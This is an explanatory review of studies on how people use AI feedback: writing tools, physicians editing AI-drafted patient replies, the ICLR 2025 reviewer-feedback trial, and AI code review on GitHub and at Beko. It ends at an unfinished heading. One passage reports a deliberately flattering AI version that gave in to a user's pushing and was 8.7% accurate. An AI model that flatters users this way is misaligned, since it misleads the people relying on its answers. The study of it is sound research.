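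Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools use one to write a cover letter. On request, the tool offered up to five ways to continue the text, and the researchers put a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions. Beforehand, half the participants watched a video about how to use the tool, and the rest watched a longer one that also explained how the tool produced its suggestions.

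Rismani and colleagues expected the better-informed group to catch more errors, and a pilot with eight people had pointed that way. In the main experiment, however, those who knew more about how the program worked found it easier to use but tended to accept a larger share of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people trusted the program too much because they felt they understood it. Language background could also explain the result, since only 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. They note this imbalance as a possible limitation. Because everyone received flawed suggestions, the experiment can't show how many fewer errors the letters would have had without them. Still, the results don't support the idea that explaining how an AI tool works is enough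 to protect people from its mistakes.

Professionals let errors through as well. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), an editor reviewed short news videos that creators had made with an AI tool and found 15 major errors and 19 minor ones. The AI had introduced 11 of the major errors and 15 of the minor ones, and the creators had filmed the videos without correcting them. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many errors the creators would have made on their own.

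In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises, 20 primary care doctors answered 18 simulated patient messages, each with a draft reply written by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

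Errors may be more likely to get through in an AI-written draft than in a critique, because a doctor who leaves a flawed draft unedited sends the error to the patient, while a writer who ignores a flawed critique keeps the original text. Tools that apply suggestions automatically, as Tao's did, remove some of this protection because one click can put the error into the text.

Poor feedback does not always make the finished work measurably worse, either. The most flattering AI in Naveed and Fain's email experiment was 8.7% accurate in a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers. The version instructed to prioritise accuracy scored 81.9%. Yet final email scores did not differ significantly between the people who used these versions. The email was a complaint about the wrong headphones, which gave an agreeable AI few facts to get wrong. Participants also had to make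 every change themselves, which gave them another chance to notice bad advice.

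## Conference reviewers revising their reviews at ICLR 2025

In October and November 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, sent reviewers for its 2025 meeting AI-written comments on their reviews. It tried to filter out bad suggestions first. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this randomised trial, which covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Reviewers changed about a quarter of the reviews that received comments.

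The revisers at ICLR 2025 were experts revising critiques they had just written of other people's work. They could ignore the AI's comments, which only they and the conference's program chairs could see. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how AI comments can also lead scientists to revise their own papers.

### From a review to a set of comments

Each ICLR paper goes to about four reviewers, who summarise it, list its strengths and weaknesses, ask questions and give scores. The organisers' program, Review Feedback Agent, checked their reviews for three kinds of fault. If a reviewer said only that a paper lacked novelty, the program prompted them to name similar earlier work. If a reviewer had misunderstood the paper or requested something it already contained, the program quoted the relevant passage. If a reviewer made an unprofessional remark, such as calling the paper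 embarrassing, the program suggested rewording it.

The program ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in five roles:

1. Two "actors" separately read the paper and the review and drafted feedback. Using two gave more variety.
2. An "aggregator" merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
3. A "critic" checked quotations and factual claims against the paper, and cut anything petty.
4. A "formatter" placed each piece of feedback next to the reviewer's comment.

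The feedback then had to pass four automated reliability tests. It had to make a suggestion instead of just praising the reviewer, address the reviewer and not the paper's authors, add something to what the reviewer had already written, and have the right format. If it failed any test, the program started over. After a second failure, the reviewer got no feedback.

None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was right about the paper. The critic checked this, and it was the same model that had drafted the feedback. The actors were also told to point out a misunderstanding only if they were certain and could quote the paper, so the program rarely commented on misunderstandings. The trial is therefore mostly about feedback on vague comments.

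The researchers selected 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and left 22,364 as controls. The program found nothing to fix in 2,692 of the selected reviews and failed the tests twice on another 829, which left 18,946 that received feedback. This means 15.7% of the selected reviews received none. Thakkar and colleagues give this share as under 8%, but their figure is a share of all the reviews in the trial, including the controls.

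### Six uptake rates from one trial

The program posted its feedback about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and reviewers could edit their reviews until 12 November. Thakkar and colleagues counted a review as updated if it had more than a handful of edits, which excluded most typo corrections. For control reviews, they counted only changes made at least an hour after submission.

| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
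|---|---|---|
| Updated reviews among those with feedback | 5,031 of 18,946 | 26.6% |
| Updated reviews among controls | 2,103 of 22,364 | 9.4% |
| Reviews that used at least one item, among those with feedback | About 4,470 of 18,946 | 23.6% |
| Items used, among all items sent | 12,222 of 69,836 | 17.5% (17.7% in the paper) |
| Items used, among those sent for updated reviews | 12,222 of 18,322 | 66.7% |
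| Average share of items used per updated review | 5,031 reviews | 69.3% |

The 26.6% includes any sizeable edit after the feedback arrived, whether or not it matched a suggestion. The 9.4% is the rate at which reviewers made such edits without feedback. Thakkar and colleagues take the difference, about 17 percentage points, as the effect of feedback on updating. But the 26.6% leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, so this is not an intention-to-treat comparison. If reviewers updated those at the same 9.4% rate, they updated 23.9% of all selected reviews, and the difference is 14.5 points. That is still a large effect and good evidence that the feedback caused many reviewers to revise.

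The 23.6% is the share of reviews with an edit that matched at least one suggestion. The 17.5% counts each suggestion separately, so a reviewer who used one of four suggestions adds one success and three failures. Both rates include reviews that reviewers did not update. The last two rates exclude those reviews, which is why they are much higher.

The last two rates also differ slightly because one is the share of all items that were used, while the other is the average of each review's share. Suppose one reviewer uses the only item she gets and another uses two of five. Together they use three of six items, or 50%, but the average of their individual rates (100% and 40%) is 70%. In the trial, too, reviewers with fewer items tended to use a larger share of them.

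It would therefore be accurate to report that reviewers used 69% of the feedback when they updated, or that they used 17.5% of it overall. A conference deciding whether to adopt the program should look at the lower figure, because it will pay for all the feedback and not only for the part that conscientious reviewers use. (The cost was about 50 cents a review.)

Thakkar and colleagues often give percentages of reviewers, but they counted reviews, and one person usually writes several. This could also make the comparison with the control group less accurate, because someone who got feedback on one review might have written the next more carefully, even if that one was in the control group.

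Claude 3.5 Sonnet also decided which items reviewers had used. *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent*, a critique by a researcher who had declined an invitation to review for ICLR 2025, objects that the trial's paper does not discuss the accuracy of these decisions, but an appendix to that paper reports a check on 222 items. People had labelled 132 of them as used, and the model agreed with about 92% of the labels. In 13 of the 15 disagreements, the model counted an item as used when the people had not. On a second look, the researchers sided with the model in 10 of the 15. The total of 12,222 may therefore be a few per cent too high.

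The check could not show whether the feedback caused the edits that matched it. The researchers could have tested this by generating feedback for control reviews without sending it, then counting how often those reviewers made the suggested changes anyway.

### Longer reviews and longer rebuttals

Between first submission and the end of the review period, reviews grew by an average of 7 words in the control group and 21 in the selected group. The 14-word difference is an intention-to-treat effect. Among reviews that had received feedback, updated reviews grew by 80 words and the others by 2.

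Reviewers who update their reviews add text without AI feedback too, so the 80 words don't measure the feedback's effect on a typical updated review. Control reviews grew by an average of 7 words although reviewers updated only 9.4% of them, so those updates must have added roughly 55 to 75 words each, depending on how much the other control reviews grew. The feedback seems to have mainly increased the number of reviewers who went back to their text, and to have had less influence on how much they wrote once they did.

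After the review period, authors had about three weeks to answer their reviewers. Their rebuttals averaged 855 words for selected reviews and 807 for controls, and reviewers' replies averaged 116 and 110 words. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, perhaps because the reviews had become clearer and easier to answer.

Clearer reviews can't easily explain the whole difference. Authors also wrote more in response to reviews that had received feedback but stayed unchanged (840 words) than to control reviews, although authors couldn't see the feedback. The unchanged reviews may have already differed from the controls, because the program had set aside reviews it classified as well written. Authors may also have written more to every reviewer of a paper when one review had improved. A longer rebuttal isn't necessarily better, and it takes authors more time.

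The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 11,500 papers the margin of error is nearly 2 points, so the trial does not rule out an increase of up to about 3 points. The organisers were not trying to change the acceptance rate, which is a poor measure of review quality because a better review can help a good paper get accepted or reveal the flaws in a weak one.

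### A hundred reviews chosen for high uptake

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that the reviews improved. (By coincidence, 89% is also the share of updated reviews that used at least one item of feedback.) In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the organisers' summary of the trial, Zou and Thakkar report that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases, but they do not say how the team chose the reviews.

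The team drew the 89% figure from updated reviews that had received three or four feedback items and used more than 60% of them, so it applies to reviewers who had followed most of the advice. Even if the figure held for every review that used any advice, the feedback would have improved about 21% of the reviews that received it.

The comparison also had no control group of reviews revised without feedback. A fairer test would have judges rate final reviews drawn at random from the selected and control groups.

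Length could also have influenced the judges. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested this at another machine learning conference, NeurIPS 2022. They took ten reviews and padded them with text that added nothing new, such as copies of the submission's abstract and repeated summaries, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Raters also gave them higher marks for covering everything a review should.

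This bias probably does not account for the full 89%. In a random pairing of ratings for the same review, the padded version would be rated higher about 64% of the time, even though Goldberg and colleagues had nearly tripled its length. The ICLR updates added only about 80 words. However, the ICLR judges saw both versions of each review, which may have made the extra text more noticeable. The revised reviews in the sample were probably clearer on the whole, but 89% likely overstates how often a revision made a review clearer.

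### Three revisions and a pasted question

Thakkar and colleagues publish three examples of reviewers using the feedback. In one, the reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The feedback suggested asking the authors to discuss this and offered two sample questions about how the method might be adapted for tasks such as object detection and what difficulties would arise. The reviewer left the complaint unchanged and pasted both questions after it, word for word.

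This counts as a used item, and it gave the authors something specific to answer. But the reviewer may not have considered whether the questions suited this paper, or what a good answer would be. The organisers had designed the program to improve reviewers' existing points without suggesting new ones, and it is hard to say which of these a sample question does. A judge comparing the two versions would find the revised review more constructive, but couldn't tell that the reviewer had only copied and pasted the questions.

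Another reviewer did much more. The reviewer had called a mathematical assumption strong, and the AI feedback included a question about why it was a problem in this case. In the revised comment, the reviewer added content that the AI had not supplied, citing two earlier papers that had gone beyond the assumption, pointing to a relevant appendix in one of them, and asking the authors what prevented them from doing the same.

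In the remaining example, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models from Meta. The AI pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and asked whether the reviewer wanted something else. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The reviewer may have meant that from the start, or may have made a new demand because they didn't want to withdraw the old one. In the second case, correct feedback led to extra work for the authors.

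All three revisions count equally towards the 12,222, although one is a copy, one adds substantial new criticism and one is hard to judge without reading the paper.

### Reviewers who saw no need to revise

Before the trial, Zou, in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, promised an anonymous survey of authors, reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them. The trial's paper reports no results from such a survey, an omission that the critic of the trial considers its main weakness. An independent team at University College London did ask reviewers about their experience, and published the answers in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*

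Of the 51 reviewers who completed the study's survey, 40 (78%) had considered revising and 29 (57%) said they had done so. The trial's update rate was 26.6%, less than half the rate reported in the survey. Survey volunteers may have paid more attention to the AI feedback than most reviewers did. The survey also counted reviewers rather than reviews, which makes a higher rate possible. For example, a reviewer who got feedback on two reviews and had an independent 26.6% chance of updating each would have a 46% chance of updating at least one.

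On average, respondents agreed slightly that the feedback was relevant and that they would use such a tool again. Their ratings of whether the feedback was useful, actionable or constructive did not differ significantly from neutral. Those who revised their reviews mostly said they had added explanations or examples, or clarified their wording. One stressed that the changes had not affected any decisions about the paper.

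Eleven respondents explained why they hadn't revised. Several found the suggestions redundant because their comments were already clear, or complained that the AI only addressed their wording. One suggested laziness as a possible reason. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30), but the team tested several background factors in a small sample, so this may be due to chance.

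The team also interviewed nine of the respondents, all men and mostly early in their careers. Several described the feedback as generic, although the program was meant to make reviews less vague. "If you're going to tell me 'to be more detailed,' then tell me how," one said. Another had asked authors for an additional experiment and explained why it was needed. The AI suggested that he also ask them why they hadn't run it, which he found strange. Others valued the prompts. One said that when he had only called a passage unclear, it helped to be asked which part was unclear and what the authors could do about it.

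Some interviewees acknowledged an improvement but still had a low opinion of the tool. One had expanded his comments from about 200 words to 250 but did not find the feedback very useful. The team attributes this to reviewers' view that judging a paper is their real work and polishing the report is secondary. Interviewees wanted help with the harder parts, such as finding related papers or checking whether an idea was new.

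Timing probably mattered as well. One interviewee said he would not go back to a review once he had finished writing it, and the feedback arrived only after that point. In the trial, reviewers who submitted well before the deadline updated their reviews more often than those who submitted late, and this was also true in the control group. Early submitters had more time left, but they may also have been more organised.

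These accounts suggest that reviewers were right not to use some of the suggestions. Neither the trial nor the survey had experts judge whether each suggestion was sound, so their results don't show how much of the other 82.5% reviewers should have used. The reliability tests screened out empty praise and bad formatting, but a suggestion could pass all four even if the reviewer had already addressed it elsewhere in the review.

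### A different experiment at ICML 2026

A later version of the ICLR study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026; the figures above come from the 2025 preprint. ICLR's retrospective on the following year's reviewing (ICLR, 2026) does not mention the feedback program. It describes using software to identify reviews that appeared to be entirely AI-written and alert the area chairs.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiment, which took place at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. It tested rules about AI use, not AI feedback. If a paper's authors agreed, the conference normally let reviewers use AI models to understand the paper or polish their own text. For a random tenth of the papers whose authors agreed, it assigned only reviewers who had to work without AI.

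Reviews were about 7% longer for papers under the permissive rule, and area chairs rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length reduced that difference to 0.04, which fits Goldberg and colleagues' finding that raters reward longer reviews. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned reviewers to one rule or the other and compared their reviews of the same paper. Reviewers allowed to use AI again wrote more, but their reviews were rated no higher.

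The ICML results can't show how AI assistance affects a review, because 22.5% of the reviewers who had to work without AI admitted in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used it. Some control reviewers at ICLR may also have used AI on their own, since Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of ICLR reviewers did so the year before. The ICLR trial therefore measured the effect of adding official AI feedback at a conference where some reviewers were already getting AI help elsewhere.

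## Open-source developers answering automated code review

Many projects develop their code in public on the website GitHub, where anyone can read AI reviewers' comments and see what programmers changed afterwards. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers there adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. Uptake of AI comments in other GitHub studies ranges from 1% to 71%, largely because the studies count different things.

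### A pull request with one suggestion

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. Other people, and increasingly AI tools, read the changes and comment on particular lines. The author revises the code, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project.

Suppose a volunteer named Ben is adding reader ratings to a library's open-source catalogue. His code works out a book's average rating with this line:

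```
return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

An AI reviewer comments that the program will crash if a book has no ratings, because it will try to divide by zero. The comment includes an inline code suggestion, which is a ready-made replacement for the line:

```
if not ratings:
    return 0
return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

GitHub introduced code suggestions for pull request reviews in 2018. Before that, pull request authors had to interpret a reviewer's comment and write the change themselves (*How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, 2025). Now they can apply, reject or edit the reviewer's suggested change (*Suggestion Bot*, 2023).

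The AI is right about the crash, but its fix is poor, because a book that nobody has rated would show a rating of zero. Ben might do better to show "not yet rated". If he does that in another part of the file, a researcher looking for the suggested code won't find it, even though the AI's comment led him to fix a real bug.

### What each study counted

Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects. AI reviewers started 155,397 of them and people started 123,393. The adoption rates cover only the conversations that contained an inline code suggestion, which were 88,011 of the AI reviewers' and 25,673 of the human reviewers'. At those rates, developers adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones. AI reviewers therefore had about as many suggestions adopted as people did, but made more than three times as many.

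A suggestion counted as adopted only if the author changed the exact line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived until the maintainers merged the pull request. Zhong and colleagues also used a looser measure, the share of conversations that led directly to any related code change. For human-written code, that share was 24.5% for AI reviewers and 47.6% for human reviewers.

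In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) compared 4,486 comments by AI reviewers with 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects. The projects ran the AI reviewers through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. The researchers used one language model to set aside comments that raised no specific issue, such as praise or advice to test thoroughly. They used another to compare the reviewed file with the merged version and judge whether the code's author had addressed at least one point in each remaining comment.

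By this measure, authors addressed 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. The paper's discussion describes these as shares of the specific comments, but its results table shows that they are shares of all comments. Among specific comments with a clear outcome, authors addressed about 79% of the human ones and 9% of the AI ones. The models' judgements can't explain the gap, because the file did not change between the comment and the merge for 80% of the AI comments, so the overall AI rate could not have been above 20%.

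In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. Of its 332,693 comments, 31,073 received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The accepted comments make up 3.4% of the total, but many developers may have fixed a problem without replying. The model that sorted the replies was told to label a reply as a rejection if it was neither an acceptance nor a question to a colleague, so the 56.3% may include some undecided replies.

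Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, classed 37,512 of 53,086 AI comments, or 71%, as useful. The comments came from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. A comment counted as useful if a person had marked its thread as resolved or had replied that the problem was fixed. A person can mark a thread as resolved with a click, without changing the code. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that developers may resolve comments that were not useful and leave useful ones open.

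| Study | What counted as uptake | Share of | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Author dealt with at least one specific point | All comments studied | 6% (0.9–19.2% by tool) | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues, strict count | Merged code resembled the suggestion | Inline code suggestions | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues, looser count | Any related code change | Conversations about human-written code | 24.5% | 47.6% |
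| Lin and colleagues | Reply accepted the comment | Comments with a reply | 36.4% | Not studied |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Thread resolved, or reply said the problem was fixed | All comments studied | 71% | Not studied |

Ben's pull request shows how far these definitions can disagree. The next table assumes that the maintainers merge it in the end.

| What Ben does | Sun | Zhong (strict) | Lin | Cynthia |
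|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the suggested code by hand, says nothing and leaves the thread open | Yes | Yes | Not counted | No |
| Fixes the crash elsewhere in the file and marks the thread as resolved | Yes | No | Not counted | Yes |
| Changes nothing but replies that he has opened a ticket to fix it later | No | No | Yes | No |
| Changes nothing and marks the thread as resolved | No | No | Not counted | Yes |

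The 71% is therefore no evidence that the tools Cynthia and colleagues studied were better than those in the other studies. The measures Sun and Zhong used are more informative about whether a comment led to a revision, because they are based on the code. The tools Sun studied used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so their very low rates are weak evidence about current tools. None of the four datasets extends beyond early 2026. Lin and colleagues found that the share of answered comments that were accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

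### Why human reviewers' comments have more effect

AI reviewers did much worse than people on all three measures that compare them, but worse advice may not explain all of the difference. People included a code suggestion in only 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers. People may have saved suggestions for small fixes they were sure of, which authors would be especially likely to accept.

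The topics of the suggestions don't explain the gap in adoption. For improvements to working code, developers adopted 59.2% of human suggestions and 16.8% of AI ones. The figures for defects were 53.7% and 16.7%, respectively.

Authority probably explains some of it. A human reviewer may be the maintainer who decides whether to merge the pull request, so ignoring that person's comment can get the whole contribution rejected. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that those with only AI reviewers never received a formal approval or request for changes. Maintainers merged 45.2% of these, compared with 68.4% of similar pull requests with only human reviewers, though people may have chosen to review the more promising submissions.

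Human reviewers also know things about a project that are hard to find in its code. Developers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that passed on such knowledge, the highest rate for any type. In one example, a reviewer told the author that a class had been renamed and gave the new name. AI reviewers made too few suggestions of this kind for Zhong and colleagues to calculate a rate.

### Reasons for rejecting a comment

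Lin and colleagues sorted the 17,500 rejections by the reason the developer gave:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The author had chosen a simpler or less polished solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The author preferred a different style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the scope of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

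In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep loading more results forever. The developer replied that the loop would end because the server determines whether there is another page. In another, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling. The developer had left it out on purpose while building a prototype, though the advice might have been sound a month later.

When CodeRabbit reported a problem that did not exist, it had misinterpreted the code it was commenting on in 43.4% of cases and how the wider system worked in another 43.0%. Only 10.3% of these false reports came from not seeing code in other files.

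Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the AI had found a real problem but the developer fixed it in a different way. Those comments were useful, even though they count as failures when success is measured strictly by adoption.

Cynthia and colleagues also found that unresolved comments had not always been rejected. Of 470 unresolved threads with a reply from the pull request's author, 114 (24%) showed that the author had accepted the advice or already acted on it. Developers most often rejected a comment because the existing code was intentional (112 threads), followed by the suggestion being incorrect (67). They dismissed the comment as worthless in only 11 threads. A reply in one of these, "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk", gave the paper its title.

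Tool makers could use past rejections to filter out bad comments before anyone sees them. Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. If rejections were as common in the test sample as in the full dataset, this filter would also have blocked about half of the comments that developers accepted or discussed. Because the training labels don't separate wrong advice from unpopular advice, the filter would learn to block both.

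### Comments that come with a fix

Developers act more often on comments that include code. Cynthia and colleagues classed 75.5% of comments with an inline code suggestion as useful, compared with 64.6% of those without one. The difference was similar for defects and for design and style. Sun and colleagues found a larger difference among specific AI comments. Developers addressed 23.2% of those that were more than half code, but only 4.2% of those with no code. For human comments, the rates were 89.9% and 71.2%.

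A ready-made fix may help because it saves work, but problems that fit into a short code suggestion are also easier to fix. Reviewers, human or AI, may leave out the code when they are unsure of the solution. To measure the effect of the fix itself, researchers could hide it from a random half of authors and leave the written comment unchanged.

Little else about the comments predicted how developers responded. Cynthia and colleagues built a statistical model from the presence of code and each comment's length, clarity, relevance and type of explanation. Given one useful comment and one that developers had not accepted, the model would identify the useful one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Whether the comment was right about the code presumably mattered more, but the model did not include that.

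A ready-made fix also makes it easier to trust the feedback too much. In Liu and Yu's study, students adopted 81% of the wrong corrections that a writing program supplied. If Ben accepts the suggestion without thinking, his catalogue will give every unrated book the worst possible score. If he also marks the thread as resolved, that would qualify as a success in both the study by Cynthia and colleagues and Zhong's strict count.

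A suggestion that is wrong at first can also lead to a good change if the developer continues the discussion. In a case described by Sun and colleagues, an AI reviewer suggested that a test check whether a data set kept its exact start and end times after the program had thinned it out. The developer objected that rounding would make an exact check fail. The AI then proposed allowing a difference of 0.02 seconds, and the developer adopted that version.

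### Core developers and occasional contributors

According to Cynthia and colleagues, core developers resolve most AI comments. The researchers defined core developers as the 20% of each project's contributors who had written or reviewed the most pull requests. Of the comments that authors resolved on their own pull requests, core developers resolved 78.1% of Copilot's, 54.6% of Cursor's and 58.4% of Codex's.

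This doesn't mean that core developers are more willing to take AI advice, because they write more pull requests and so probably receive more comments. A fair comparison needs the share of comments that each group acts on, and Sun and colleagues provide something close to that. Developers with no more than 124 earlier contributions to the project addressed 16.1% of specific AI comments, compared with 3.3% for those with more than 1,013.

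The replies to unresolved comments show the same pattern. Peripheral developers, meaning everyone outside the core, had accepted the advice in 32% of the sampled threads, compared with 19% for core developers. Core developers more often defended the code as intentional (29% versus 17%) and less often called the suggestion incorrect (11% versus 19%).

Newcomers probably make more mistakes that an AI reviewer can catch, and they know less about a project's conventions, so they may benefit more from the comments. But they may also be worse at spotting bad advice, like the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Neither study checked whether the comments were correct, so a higher uptake rate among newcomers could mean that the comments help them more or that they accept more bad advice. Projects also differ in which tools they use and how experienced their contributors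 are, which could explain some of the gap that Sun and colleagues found.

### What adopted suggestions did to the code

Besides studying how often developers adopted suggestions, Zhong and colleagues measured the code before and after adoption. An early version of their paper gives results for 2,125 AI suggestions and 1,257 human ones. A revision enlarged the samples to 5,518 and 3,467, still fewer than half of the adopted suggestions. Many of the rest changed documentation or settings, or were in programming languages the measuring software does not support.

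In the early version, AI suggestions increased cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate routes a program can take through its code, by an average of 0.085, or roughly one extra route for every 12 suggestions. Human suggestions left it almost unchanged (−0.002). The number of statements, or individual instructions, rose by 0.216 after AI suggestions, or roughly one extra statement for every five suggestions, and by 0.108 after human ones.

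These increases are small and don't by themselves mean that the code got worse. The suggestion to Ben adds one route and two statements because the program now has to check for books without ratings. His code scores worse on both measures, but it no longer crashes.

AI and human reviewers also suggested different kinds of changes. About 38% of the AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of the human ones, and fixing a defect often means adding a check for a case the author overlooked. Human reviewers mostly suggested improvements to code that already worked, which can make it shorter. The comparison did not adjust for this difference, so it may reflect what the reviewers commented on more than how well they wrote code.

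However, extra complexity gives programmers more routes through the code to test and understand, and a check for a situation that can never occur is unnecessary. If AI reviewers often persuade authors to add such checks, the increases in complexity could be an early sign of code that is harder to maintain. But only six of the 111 measures differed significantly between AI and human suggestions: four of complexity, two of size, and none of how well the parts of a program are separated.

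None of these studies assigned AI review at random, so none of them measures whether it improved the code. To measure that, researchers would need to check whether the revised code had fewer bugs, or have programmers judge both versions without knowing which was which. They would also need a comparison with similar pull requests that received no AI comments.

### How much non-adoption is under-use?

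When developers explain why they rejected an AI comment, they usually give a reasonable answer. In the CodeRabbit study, developers made 58% of rejections because the comment was wrong, redundant or out of scope, and another 24% because of deliberate compromises, such as keeping a prototype simple. The remaining 18% or so were based on personal preference. Developers may have rejected useful advice in some of these cases, although a project can have good reasons to stick to its own style.

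This estimate depends on the developers being right. Lin and colleagues classified a problem as non-existent if the developer's reply indicated that it was, without testing the code. A developer who wrongly insisted that a bug couldn't happen would count as having correctly rejected a false alarm. Developers defending their own code will surely do this sometimes, but the replies can't show how often.

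Most AI review comments get no reply. Developers answered 9% of the CodeRabbit comments and 7% of the unresolved comments in the study by Cynthia and colleagues. Sun and colleagues found only 50 replies to more than 4,000 unaddressed AI comments. Some developers who didn't reply may have read the comment and seen that it was wrong, while others may never have read it.

Some evidence suggests that developers address more comments when they pay attention to the review. With one of the tools Sun and colleagues studied, developers addressed 12.8% of specific comments when someone had requested the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically. People who request a review are presumably more likely to read it, but they may also request one when they suspect that something is wrong.

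Ignoring AI comments altogether can be a sensible policy. Suppose one comment in ten reveals a real bug and each takes three minutes to check. A developer then spends half an hour for every bug found, which is well worth it for software that handles payments but perhaps not for a weekend project. Someone who skips all ten comments misses one sound suggestion but may still have made a reasonable choice.

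Under-use is therefore probably more common among the unanswered comments than among the explained rejections, but these studies don't show how common it is. Experts could find out by trying to reproduce the bugs reported in a random sample of unanswered comments. They would need to do the same for adopted suggestions, because none of the four studies measured how many of those were flawed.

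## Automated code review inside companies

Developers in a company usually have less freedom to ignore a code review than volunteers on GitHub. Their employer can require an answer to every comment, and colleagues may be waiting for the change. Partly for this reason, uptake in companies can look very high compared with the 16.6% of AI suggestions that developers adopted in the public projects Zhong and colleagues studied. At the home appliance maker Beko, developers marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, but pull requests took longer to close.

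### A label for every comment at Beko

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) examined three of Beko's software projects in *Automated Code Review In Practice*. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 left an average of 3.65 comments on each pull request. From May 2024, developers had to label every comment on their pull request before they could close it. They chose "resolved" if they had implemented the suggestion, "won't fix" if it was faulty or impossible to implement, and "closed" if they had left it for some other reason. They labelled 73.8% of 1,408 comments on merged pull requests as "resolved" and 21.3% as "won't fix".

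As on GitHub, developers could choose "resolved" without changing anything, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have. They counted only 157 commits (saved sets of changes) after review comments, but more than 1,000 comments were labelled as resolved. One commit can address several comments, and the count may leave out pull requests on which no person commented, so the gap doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. It is still a reason not to treat 73.8% as the share of comments that changed the code.

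The labels also had little to do with how much authors liked the comments. In the first project, authors rated the AI's comments 4.04 out of 5 on average but labelled only 55% as resolved. In the third, they rated the comments 3.00 on average but labelled 90% as resolved. There were only 38 ratings in all, so the averages are rough.

Across the three projects, the average time to close a pull request rose by 42% after the tool arrived:

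| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Authors may have needed the extra time to fix real problems. They also had to read and label comments that led to no change, and one developer complained that each fix triggered a new review with less useful comments. Holidays could have contributed, because much of the data came from the summer. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

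The second project got faster, and its human reviewers almost stopped commenting. The AI may have already dealt with what they would have said, and they may also have looked less carefully. One developer at Beko warned that reviewers might assume the bot would have reported any remaining problem.

In a survey of 22 developers, 14 (64%) saw a minor improvement in code quality from automated review, although the paper's discussion gives the figure as 68.8%. Cihan and colleagues did not count bugs or grade the code, so the survey is the study's only direct evidence on quality.

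### Atlassian's evaluation of its own tool

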